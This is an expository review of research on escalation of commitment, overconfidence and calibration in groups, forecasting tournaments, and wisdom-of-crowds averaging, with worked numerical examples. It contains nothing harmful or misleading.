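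Sunk costs can influence people even when they have no good reason to keep what they invested in. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. People's tendency to value things more once they own them explained only about a third of the effect.

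Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what was already invested. Kerr and colleagues knew of only one study that compared how sunk costs affect groups and individuals, and it found groups more biased. There is now more evidence, but much of it depends on a task whose basic result has been hard to replicate.

### Staw's investment task

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a company's chief financial officer. The company's earnings were falling, and it had $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students chose between the two, while others learned that another executive had already chosen.

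The students then saw five more years of results. For half of them, the chosen division had recovered and the other had kept losing money. For the rest, the results were reversed. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave their division about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Staw's test treats this difference as escalation, an error of commission, because who made the first investment shouldn't change how promising the next one is. The $13 million alone doesn't prove a mistake, since someone might reasonably believe that a struggling division needs more money.

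Everyone in this task has the same $10 million sunk cost, so the task tests whether responsibility for an investment makes people add to it. That is a narrower question than whether they give weight to money already spent.

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants. Participants gave more money to whichever division had done well, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. Only 11% split the money evenly, which suggests that they weren't answering carelessly.

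This is a serious failure to replicate, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Białek and colleagues calculated that their sample could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.26 standard deviations between two halves of the participants. But escalation concerns only the half who received bad news, and a standard test on that many people would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more. They also left out a step in which Staw's students had to justify their first choice in writing. If people escalate to defend their past decisions, that step may have strengthened the effect.

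Other attempts have had mixed results. One found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's result.

Economists usually pay participants according to their decisions and avoid deceiving them. Martens and Orzen (2021) did the same in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, varying who had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether it came with a gain or a loss. People responded differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they had made the investment themselves. This supports Staw's view that responsibility matters, but suggests that bad news alone is not enough to produce the effect he found.

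### Why people keep investing

Staw attributed escalating commitment to self-justification. Abandoning a project means admitting that starting it was a mistake, so people keep investing to avoid that admission. A person who inherited the project has less to justify and should find it easier to stop.

A rival explanation is that people treat the money already spent as a loss they might still recover. Suppose a firm has spent $10 million and can spend $5 million more for a 30% chance of getting all $15 million back. The extra investment loses $0.5 million on average. Under the square-root version of prospect theory used earlier for the disease problem, stopping feels like a loss of 3.2 (√10), while continuing feels like a loss of 2.7 (0.7 × √15), so the firm continues. A manager who regarded the $10 million as gone would see a 30% chance of gaining $10 million and a 70% chance of losing $5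 million. Continuing would then feel like a loss of about 0.6, compared with 0 for stopping, so the manager would stop. On this account, escalation is a framing effect, and someone who inherited the project could make the same mistake if they adopted the original reference point.

People may also keep going because the project is nearly finished. Spending and progress usually rise together, so what looks like a sunk cost effect may be a desire to finish. In experiments published in 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately and found that progress mattered much more than the amount spent. Considering progress is partly sensible, because a project that is 90% complete usually costs less to finish than one that is 10% complete. It becomes a bias when people finish a project that is no longer worth the remaining cost.

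In Staw's task, people who choose a division probably like it better than the other one, while people who inherit the choice may not. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that these preferences could account for the entire effect of responsibility. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found only a small effect of preferences and concluded that they could not fully explain the responsibility effect. But they also found no more escalation in studies where participants had made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned it to them. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points out that this is a problem for the self-justification account too, since real responsibility should have a stronger effect than imaginary responsibility.

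The same article describes three experiments that tested several of these causes with real money. Participants played a simplified form of poker against a computer, paying to reveal one shared card at a time or quitting and keeping their remaining points. In some rounds the computer made the early bets for them. People were more likely to continue after their own bets than after the computer's, even when the researchers took participants' preferences into account. They were also more likely to continue when they had preferred the initial investment and when outcomes were presented as losses.

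In the first experiment, with 51 people, players quit more often in the later stages of a round, when they had already spent more and were closer to the end. Sunk costs and progress may still have influenced them, because each card cost twice as much as the one before. The result shows that people can abandon an investment when the price of continuing rises quickly.

### Groups compared with individuals

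The self-justification account doesn't clearly predict whether groups should escalate more. Members share the responsibility, so each has less to defend, but they have also committed themselves in front of colleagues. In 1984 Max Bazerman, Toni Giuliano and Alan Appelman predicted that a group would be more likely than an individual to notice that continuing made no sense, because more people were involved. If nobody noticed, they expected the members to reinforce one another's reasons and commit more than an individual would.

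Comparing average investments could miss differences in how often groups and individuals escalate and how much they invest when they do. Suppose 60% of individuals each put an unjustified $5 million into a failing project, while 40% of groups each put in $7.5 million. The average unjustified investment is $3 million for both. Bazerman's team adapted Staw's task and found that, after bad results, both groups and individuals invested more if they had made the first decision.

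Glen Whyte's 1993 study contradicted the prediction that groups would escalate less often than individuals. Whyte gave individuals and groups six scenarios and found that groups escalated more often, and more severely when they did. Using six scenarios instead of one makes the result less likely to depend on the details of a single story.

Majority rule could explain why groups escalated more often. If 70% of individuals would continue a failing project, 84% of five-person groups would do so by majority vote. If any member who favored stopping could demonstrate to the others that it was the right choice, a group would continue only when all five members were wrong, which would happen 17% of the time. The argument for stopping seems easy to demonstrate, since anyone can point out that the money already spent can't be recovered.

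In *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations*, Smith, Tindale and Steiner (1998) found that both individuals and groups showed the sunk cost effect. When group members disagreed, majorities that favored the mistaken choice were more powerful than minorities that favored the economically rational one. Evidently, the correct argument didn't persuade other members as readily as the solution to a puzzle does once someone explains it.

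Smith and colleagues attribute this to two shared ways of understanding the task. Someone who says "we've already put so much into this" appeals to the common belief that waste is bad, while someone who says "only future costs matter" appeals to an economic rule. Most people can see the sense in both, so the minority finds it hard to dismiss the argument of a majority that worries about waste. On the Linda problem, by contrast, the wrong answer was more persuasive than the right one. The two sunk-cost arguments may be more evenly matched, which would give the size of each faction more influence.

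If so, groups should escalate less than individuals when only a minority of members want to continue because of sunk costs. This could help explain a result from Curseu and colleagues, who gave their project professionals six escalation tasks involving money or time already spent. Groups that decided jointly escalated more over money, but less over time, than groups in which one person decided after consulting the others. Majority pressure would produce this pattern if most members wanted to recover lost money but only a few wanted to recover lost time. However, this explanation needs evidence about members' initial opinions, and the same pattern could also arise if the two kinds of task led to different discussions.

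Many projects also involve a series of decisions. *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001) reports an experiment in which individuals and three-person groups made repeated allocations in a version of Staw's task. Groups put more money into the failing option than individuals did, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference emerged only after several decisions. An experiment with a single round might therefore miss it.

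Small differences can build up over several rounds. Suppose each round is an independent yes-or-no decision with the same odds as before, so that individuals continue 70% of the time and five-person groups 84%. After four rounds, 24% of individuals would still be investing, compared with 49% of groups. Real decisions are not independent, because members remember what they said last time, which could make a group either more entrenched or quicker to notice a pattern of failure.

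Loss framing seems to matter in groups as well. In *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, Rutledge (1995) told three-person groups that a failing project had started on either their own recommendation or another team's. Groups invested more when the recommendation had been theirs, and this effect was stronger when the consequences were framed as losses rather than savings. The experiment did not test individuals, so it doesn't show whether groups are more susceptible to escalation than individuals are.

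The evidence leans toward groups escalating more than individuals. Whyte's study and the experiment with repeated allocations both found this, while Smith's team found the effect in both groups and individuals. But there are few studies, and the original effect in individuals has been unreliable, so the difference between groups and individuals also needs large replications.

### When persisting is reasonable

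Past spending can legitimately affect a decision if it changes what the decision-maker stands to gain. In the poker experiments, by the time only one card was hidden, a player had bet 150 points and had to bet another 160 to continue. Winning returned twice the total bet, or 620 points. Ignoring ties, it made sense to continue with any chance of winning above about 26% (160/620). The earlier bets were sunk, but they had made the prize larger. If the prize had been only twice the last bet, the player would have needed a 50% chance. Similarly, a company that has built half a bridge can get a whole one by paying for only the remaining half.

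Bad results are also imperfect evidence of failure. Suppose 30% of good divisions and 80% of poor ones lose money over five years. A manager who was initially 80% sure that a division was good should still be 60% sure after it loses money. A colleague who began at 50% should now be only 27% sure. If the manager then invests more than the colleague, the reason may be their different initial beliefs rather than a need for self-justification.

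This makes group escalation harder to judge, because discussion often makes members more confident in a shared preference. If that confidence came from repetition and not from new evidence, they were already overconfident when they chose the project, and they will persist too long even if they respond correctly to every new result.

Stopping too early is also a mistake. In the poker experiments, people who had not made the earlier bets were more likely to quit when they should have continued. A remedy that only makes people less attached to their projects could therefore replace persisting too long with quitting too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failure and abandoning a promising product too soon affect managers' later decisions differently.

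### A bank's attempt to curb escalation

If responsibility causes escalation, an organization could reduce it by having someone new decide whether to continue a project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this idea in a working organization and found conditional support for it. But *Vicarious Entrapment* argues that a psychological connection between the new decision-maker and the old one, such as loyalty, could undo the benefit. This is a particular problem for committees, because replacing the chair leaves most of the people who backed the project in place.

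In a 2002 paper, Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied a bank that had adopted similar safeguards. Lending officers rated each borrower's risk. When a rating worsened, the bank monitored the loan more closely and could transfer it to different staff. These measures seemed to reduce escalation where the bank applied them.

However, the prospect of the measures seemed to make officers reluctant to give deteriorating borrowers the worse ratings that would trigger intervention. An officer who wanted to protect a doubtful loan no longer had to argue for lending more money, but could keep control of the loan by leaving its rating unchanged.

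Some officers may have had good reasons to expect a borrower to recover, so a delayed downgrade isn't always escalation. But the bank's safeguard depended on reports from the people whose judgment it was meant to check. An independent reviewer could rate the loans instead, or the bank could use signs of trouble that officers don't control, such as missed payments. However, a lending officer who knows the borrower may see trouble months before a payment is missed.

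## Confidence and calibration of group judgments

How much bad news should stop a project depends on how confident the group had reason to be when it started. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence because researchers had often assumed that they share a cause. Overestimation means overrating one's own performance, such as expecting eight right answers on a quiz and getting six. Overplacement means exaggerating how well one did compared with other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate.

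A person can have a low opinion of their performance and still be overprecise, meaning too confident in that opinion. In Moore and Healy's example, people are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains an unknown number. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) reports that these ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time.

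Suppose Omar gives 90% confidence intervals for the lengths of 20 rivers. If he were well calibrated, about 18 of the intervals would contain the true length, but only 10 do. If his errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains the true length half the time extends 0.67 standard deviations on either side of his estimate, while one that contains it 90% of the time extends 1.64. To be well calibrated, he would need to make his intervals about 2.4 times as wide.

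A common measure for events that either happen or don't is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. It ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 90%. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62.

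This heavily penalizes unjustified confidence. If only 70% of the events that someone rates at 90% happen, the average score is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62, or 0.50. A person who knew nothing and always said 50% would do equally well. Rating those events at 70% would have lowered the average to 0.42.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

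### How wide groups make their intervals

Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry compared the intervals of groups and individuals in 1989. According to *Group deliberation*, the groups were more accurate but also gave narrower intervals, so they were about as overprecise as individuals. For example, if individuals' errors have a standard deviation of 100 and they allow 67 on either side of their estimates, their intervals contain the truth half the time. If groups reduce the standard deviation to 80 but allow only 54, theirs do too. These groups would be right to be more confident than individuals, but they would still be far too confident.

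*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites the same experiment as evidence that groups can reduce overconfidence. Both accounts could be fair if the groups' intervals contained the truth slightly more often than individuals' did, since one writer might call that similar and another an improvement. Either way, the experiment doesn't suggest that discussion nearly eliminates overprecision. The groups also showed a lot of overplacement, since 98% of participants believed their group's judgments were in the more accurate half.

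Groups may be more accurate for reasons other than discussion. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* describes an experiment with 324 students in which groups of 3, 7 and 11 exchanged feedback face to face or in writing. The average estimates of nominal groups were somewhat more accurate than those of either the face-to-face or the written-feedback groups.

Combining separate intervals is harder than combining separate estimates. Suppose three people give 90% intervals for the length of the Orinoco, which is about 2,100 kilometers, and their intervals are 1,000 to 1,400, 1,300 to 1,900 and 1,800 to 2,600. Averaging the lower and upper ends gives an interval from about 1,370 to 1,970, which excludes the true length. This interval is only as wide as the members' intervals are on average, even though their disagreement suggests that they know less than they think. Taking the lowest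 and highest ends gives 1,000 to 2,600, which contains the true length but isn't very informative.

*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) compared ways of combining people's interval estimates, using data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 95 bank traders and students gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Orinoco. Individual intervals contained the true value 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds helped only a little, even with dozens of people. Using the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound brought the rate close to 100%, which made the groups underconfident, since 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time.

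Park and Budescu found that a compromise worked better: they took the lower quartile of the low ends, the point below which a quarter of them fall, and the upper quartile of the high ends. In a second set of data, where intervals were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, this method reached 81.5% with groups of eight, while averaging never got above 65%. But in a third set, individuals' 90% intervals contained the truth 82% of the time, and the quartile method made them too wide. Taking the median of the low ends and the median of the high ends worked better. The best way to combine intervals therefore depends on how overconfident the members are, which a group may not know until it has checked their past answers.

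### Agreement among people who share evidence

Agreement should make group members more confident only to the extent that their evidence was separate. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows that forecasts alone don't reveal whether it was. Suppose someone picks a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it and gets heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is then 2/3. If two members each forecast 2/3, their combined forecast should still be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw separate flips of that coin.

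Suppose the probability that a coin is biased toward heads is 1/2, and seeing one flip land heads raises it to 2/3. Two people who saw the same flip should still say 2/3 after talking to each other, but if they saw separate flips that both landed heads, they should say 4/5. They each start out saying 2/3 in either case, so they have to ask each other what they saw to know whether to become more confident.

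When group members average their numerical estimates, treating shared evidence as independent makes them overconfident, and more so in larger groups. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 10, and half of its variance comes from evidence that everyone shares. The average of four members' estimates then has a standard deviation of 7.9, but members who think their errors are independent will expect it to be 5. Their 90% intervals will contain the truth only 70% of the time. With 16 members making the same mistake, the average is slightly more accurate, but their intervals contain the truth only 43% of the time.

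A confident group may also see less reason to listen to outsiders. In 2012 Minson and Mueller reported that pairs gave less weight to outside information than individuals did. The article *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* cites a reply by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, who argued that groups do this "because they should".

Pairs can be right to give advice less weight than individuals do. If one person and an adviser have made equally good, independent estimates, the person should give the advice a weight of one-half. A pair that has already averaged two such estimates should give it one-third, because it is now one opinion among three. But if both partners relied on the same evidence and made the same error, their agreement adds nothing, and the pair should give the advice a weight of one-half. Pairs neglect advice only if they give it less weight than would make their final estimates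 most accurate.

### Following the most confident member

People's confidence can help a group decide whom to believe. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had worked separately and, for each question, took the more confident person's answer. This rule beat the better member of each pair on questions that most people answered correctly, but did worse than the worse member on questions that most people got wrong. On those questions, it would have been best to take the less confident person's answer.

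Koriat proposes that confidence reflects how consistently the clues that come to mind support an answer. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so confidence tracks what most people would say, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose 70% of the clues on a question favor the wrong answer. Each person thinks of three clues at random and goes with the majority, feeling most confident if all three agree. About 78% of people will choose the wrong answer and 22% the right one. All three clues will agree for 44% of the people who are wrong, but for only 13% of those who are right. If pairs follow the more confident member and settle ties by chance, they will be right 16% of the time, less often than individuals. If 70% of the clues favor the right answer instead, individuals will be right 78% of the time and pairs 84%.

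Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), tested whether discussion would prevent the harm caused by simply taking the more confident partner's answer. Eighty students worked in pairs, deciding which of two irregular lines was longer, first separately and then together. Most people in an earlier experiment had chosen the wrong line on half of the 16 problems. Discussion reduced accuracy on these misleading problems and improved it on the others, and both changes were larger than taking the more confident partner's answer would have produced. Discussion also made people more confident in their wrong answers on the misleading problems. General-knowledge questions gave very similar results.

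People have little to argue about when judging irregular lines, though. Koriat notes that on reasoning problems, Trouche and colleagues found that groups tended to adopt the correct answer even when its supporter was less confident than the others, which fits the earlier evidence on demonstrability. Koriat also adjusted the confidence rule for each person's usual level of confidence. Without that adjustment, someone who is sure of everything would win most disagreements, a difficulty that real groups face.

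Bang and Frith describe a method that can help when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will agree. The group then favors the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to say yes. "No" is then more popular than expected, because those who know that the capital is Canberra also know that many people get it wrong. This method has outperformed majority voting and weighting answers by confidence.

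Confidence also matters when a group estimates a number. Suppose three people guess the attendance at a concert as 480, 700 and 900, and the true figure is 500. Their unweighted average is 693. If the group gives the most confident person's guess 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, its estimate is 608 if that person guessed 480, but 776 if that person guessed 900.

In *Wise Teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock studied whether groups' confidence matched their knowledge. Poorly calibrated groups were less likely to benefit from working together and gave less accurate answers. In the concert example, it matters whether the more confident members know more than the others. If everyone is equally overconfident, the weight given to each member's opinion doesn't change.

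### Teams in forecasting tournaments

The largest test of teams' confidence comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Five university groups competed to forecast world events, such as whether the United Nations would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive either about an hour of training in probability or none.

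Over three years, Moore and colleagues collected 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions. They compared people's confidence in the outcomes they thought most likely with how often those outcomes occurred.

| Forecasters | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
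| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Working in a team raised confidence by almost one point and accuracy by about two, with or without training. Relative bias was therefore slightly negative, at −1.5 points without training and −1.3 with it, but neither difference was statistically significant after Moore and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Training reduced overconfidence mainly by making people less confident.

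Teams also had little overconfidence to remove, since forecasters overall were overconfident by an average of about 2 points, compared with 9 in a review of earlier research. The forecasters were mostly well-educated volunteers who received regular scores. But events they forecast with 100% confidence happened only 84% of the time.

The evidence that teams improved accuracy is much stronger. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues also had some people work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts. These people were more accurate than those who saw no forecasts from others, but less accurate than teams, which suggests that teams also benefited from sharing reasons and news articles.

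Mellers and colleagues treated forecasters as independent observations even though teammates influenced one another. If a correction for this halved the test statistics from the second year, the statistic for accuracy would fall from 63 to about 31 and remain highly significant. The statistic for calibration would fall from 7.1 to about 3.5, just short of the usual significance threshold of 3.8.

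Better forecasters can also get worse scores when something surprising happens. For one question, forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams had a worse average Brier score on this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores. One surprise doesn't show that 15% was too low, so researchers judge calibration over many questions.

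In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in five teams of 12. In the last week before questions closed, their average Brier score was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. But the project had no similar set of top forecasters working alone that year, so it is unclear how much of the superforecasters' success came from teamwork.

These experiments measured how working in a team affected each member's own forecasts. Members didn't have to agree on a joint answer, they never met in person, and the project encouraged them to challenge one another. A committee that has to agree on one number in an afternoon might not do as well.

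### Why an averaged forecast can be too cautious

The project also combined its members' forecasts into a single probability for each question. Its best method then pushed that probability closer to 0 or 1, which researchers call extremizing. This can improve calibration because an average of well-calibrated forecasts is usually underconfident.

Averaging people's probability estimates can give an answer that is too close to 50%. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two people each see a separate flip. If both see heads, each estimates a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed, so their average is also 2/3, but the two flips together make the probability 4/5. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, their estimates of 2/3 and 0 average to 1/3, but the correct probability is 0 because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

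*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that people make their forecasts less extreme to allow for what they don't know, but a plain average doesn't correct for this when others in the group may have the missing information. Random error also pulls averages toward the middle, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and three people give odds that are five times too low, exactly right and five times too high. Their probabilities are 79%, 95% and 99%, which average 91%. The median is still 95%, so using it avoids the second problem but not the first.

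A simple way to extremize is to convert the forecasts to odds, take their geometric mean and raise it to a power *a*. For the two people who both saw heads, the mean odds are 2. If they saw separate flips, *a* should be 2, which gives odds of 4 and a probability of 80%. If they saw the same flip, *a* should be 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that people can choose *a* to fit past results. A fair test has to fix *a* before the new questions are resolved.

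Extremizing can also make a group's forecast less accurate when members are very overconfident. Suppose two people start from even odds and each has independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%, but both say 90%. Together their evidence justifies only about 84%, so their average is already too high, and extremizing would raise it further. The tournament's forecasters were only slightly overconfident, so extremizing could still help.

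How much a forecast needs extremizing also depends on how much information the members have shared. Satopää and colleagues found that forecasts from teams of superforecasters needed little or none. This makes sense if teammates had already shared most of what they knew, because extremizing would then count the same evidence twice.

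## Averaging estimates and the effect of seeing others' answers

The simplest way to turn several estimates into one is to average them. At a livestock show in Plymouth, England, visitors competed to guess the weight of an ox's carcass. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analyzed 787 of their guesses. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198 pounds. The blog post *vox populi* (2011) gives the mean as 1,197 pounds, which is even closer.

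People now call this the wisdom of crowds, and later accounts sometimes exaggerate it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the median as better than any of the individual guesses. But Galton's table of percentiles implies that nearly a tenth of the guesses, or about 70, were closer to the truth than the median was.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

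Averaging reduces random error but not a shared bias, such as one caused by a faulty scale. Suppose several people's estimates share a bias *b*, and each also has a personal error with a mean of zero. The expected squared error of their average is then *b*² plus the variance of the average personal error.

If people have read the same newspaper or learned the same method, their personal errors will tend to go in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The sum of all *n* errors then has a variance of *n*σ² from the errors themselves and *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Dividing by *n*² turns the sum into an average:

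Expected squared error = *b*² + σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*

The table below uses a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Number of people | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 200 | 290 |
| 10 | 140 | 248 |
| 100 | 104 | 223 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 220 |

With correlated errors, the expected squared error never falls below 220. The bias accounts for 100 of this, as it does for one person, and the correlation accounts for the other 120. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging the estimates of even an unlimited number of people reduces noise only as much as averaging those of 3.3 independent people would.

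Shared bias and correlated error look the same on a single question because most people miss in the same direction. Over many questions, a shared bias pushes estimates the same way each time, so a group that knows its record can correct for it. But correlated errors might make everyone guess too high on one question and too low on the next.

### Does seeing others' answers spoil the average?

Members of a real group usually hear one another's estimates, which could make their errors more alike. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 students in Zurich, divided into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and earned money for getting close. They sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the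 group's average on two questions, everyone's individual answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

Seeing others' answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The students still became more confident. The correct answer also ended up farther from the middle of the group's estimates and closer to the edge.

Estimates can become less diverse without making their average less accurate. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 80, 110 and 140. Their average is 110, with a squared error of 100, which is the individuals' average squared error of 700 minus the variance of 600. If each person then moves 80% of the way to the average, their estimates become 104, 110 and 116.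 The squared error of the average is still 100, but the individuals' average squared error drops to 124.

If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. A 2011 reanalysis by Farrell found that this happened in the Zurich experiment. Someone who asks the group for advice may still be worse off. In the example, the three people now nearly agree, and their range no longer includes the truth.

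### Networks with and without a center

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment, which Becker published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. In it, 1,040 people in 26 online networks of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, then revised their answers twice after seeing the average of their contacts' estimates. Everyone had the same number of contacts in 13 decentralized networks, while one randomly chosen person in each of the other 13 had many more than anyone else. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

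| Network | Change in error of the mean | Change in error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | −10% | −12% |
| Centralized, central person pulling toward the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Centralized, central person pulling away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

People who revised their answers alone showed no significant change as a group. Centralized networks did not reliably improve overall, because their results depended on who was in the center. The researchers could separate helpful central people from unhelpful ones in the table only because they knew the right answers.

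If everyone moved toward the average at the same rate, the average would not change, so the improvement in decentralized networks needs an explanation. Becker found that people with more accurate first estimates revised them less. Suppose the truth is 100, Ines says 100 and Jon says 160, for an average of 130. If Ines moves 20% of the way toward Jon's estimate and Jon moves halfway toward hers, their new estimates are 112 and 130, and the average falls to 121. This pattern arose partly because accurate people already agreed more with their contacts, but after Becker allowed for that, the correlation between initial error and the size of the revision was still 0.25.

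This mechanism works only if inaccurate people are more willing to change their minds than accurate people. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. On questions that draw confident wrong answers, inaccurate people may keep their original answers.

Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce the improvement in the group's average, though individuals still became more accurate. He notes that the effect on the average may have been too weak to detect in such noisy forecasts, and makes a similar argument about the Zurich sample. The evidence that seeing others' estimates helps individuals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the group's average.

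*The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) examined whether shared political loyalties prevent either benefit. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarization despite political bias.

### Averaging the answers of small discussion groups

The Zurich students and Becker's participants saw other people's estimates but could not ask for the reasons behind them. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested discussion with an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Everyone first estimated eight quantities alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight questions, after which everyone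 answered all eight again alone.

The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses. But the average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses.

Discussion can produce this pattern if it reduces bias but makes groups differ more from one another. Suppose separate guesses have a bias of 10 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error is 180 for the average of five guesses and just over 100 for the average of 1,400. Now suppose an agreed answer has a bias of only 5 but a variance of 155. The expected squared error is again 180 for one such answer, but about 64 for the average of four.

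The Buenos Aires data fit this explanation. The agreed answers were less biased than the average of members' first guesses, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.03). Members of the same group gave more similar answers after talking, while the averages of different groups moved further apart. Drawing revised answers from separate groups therefore helped, and five people from five different groups did better on average than the whole audience had before discussion.

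Thinking again did little by itself, since answers to questions that the groups had not discussed barely improved. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven ways of combining the first guesses, including taking the median and following the most confident member, but none was as accurate as the agreed answers. In a smaller laboratory experiment, participants said that they had mostly reached agreement by sharing arguments.

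The p-values in this study, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, greatly overstate how certain the results are, because they come from 1,000 random resamplings of the same 280 groups answering the same four questions. More resamplings would make the p-values smaller without adding evidence. The size of the improvement is more informative, but it varied between questions, and four questions are a small sample of what people might need to estimate.

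### Skewed guesses and the choice of an average

These experiments also disagree because people's guesses about unfamiliar quantities are usually skewed, with most too low and a few enormous. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that the answers to most of its 32 questions roughly followed a bell curve when put on a logarithmic scale. The choice of average can matter a lot, as the Zurich students' first guesses show.

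| Question about Switzerland | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* guesses, which limits the effect of very large guesses. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases, while the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, was closer in 77%. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error on a logarithmic scale, while Becker measured it in ordinary units.

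The two scales can lead to different conclusions about the same discussion. Suppose three people guess 10, 100 and 400, and then all adopt their arithmetic mean of 170. The arithmetic mean is unchanged, but the geometric mean rises from 74 to 170 and the median from 100 to 170. Social influence has made both of these measures more accurate if the true value is 150, but less accurate if it is 80.

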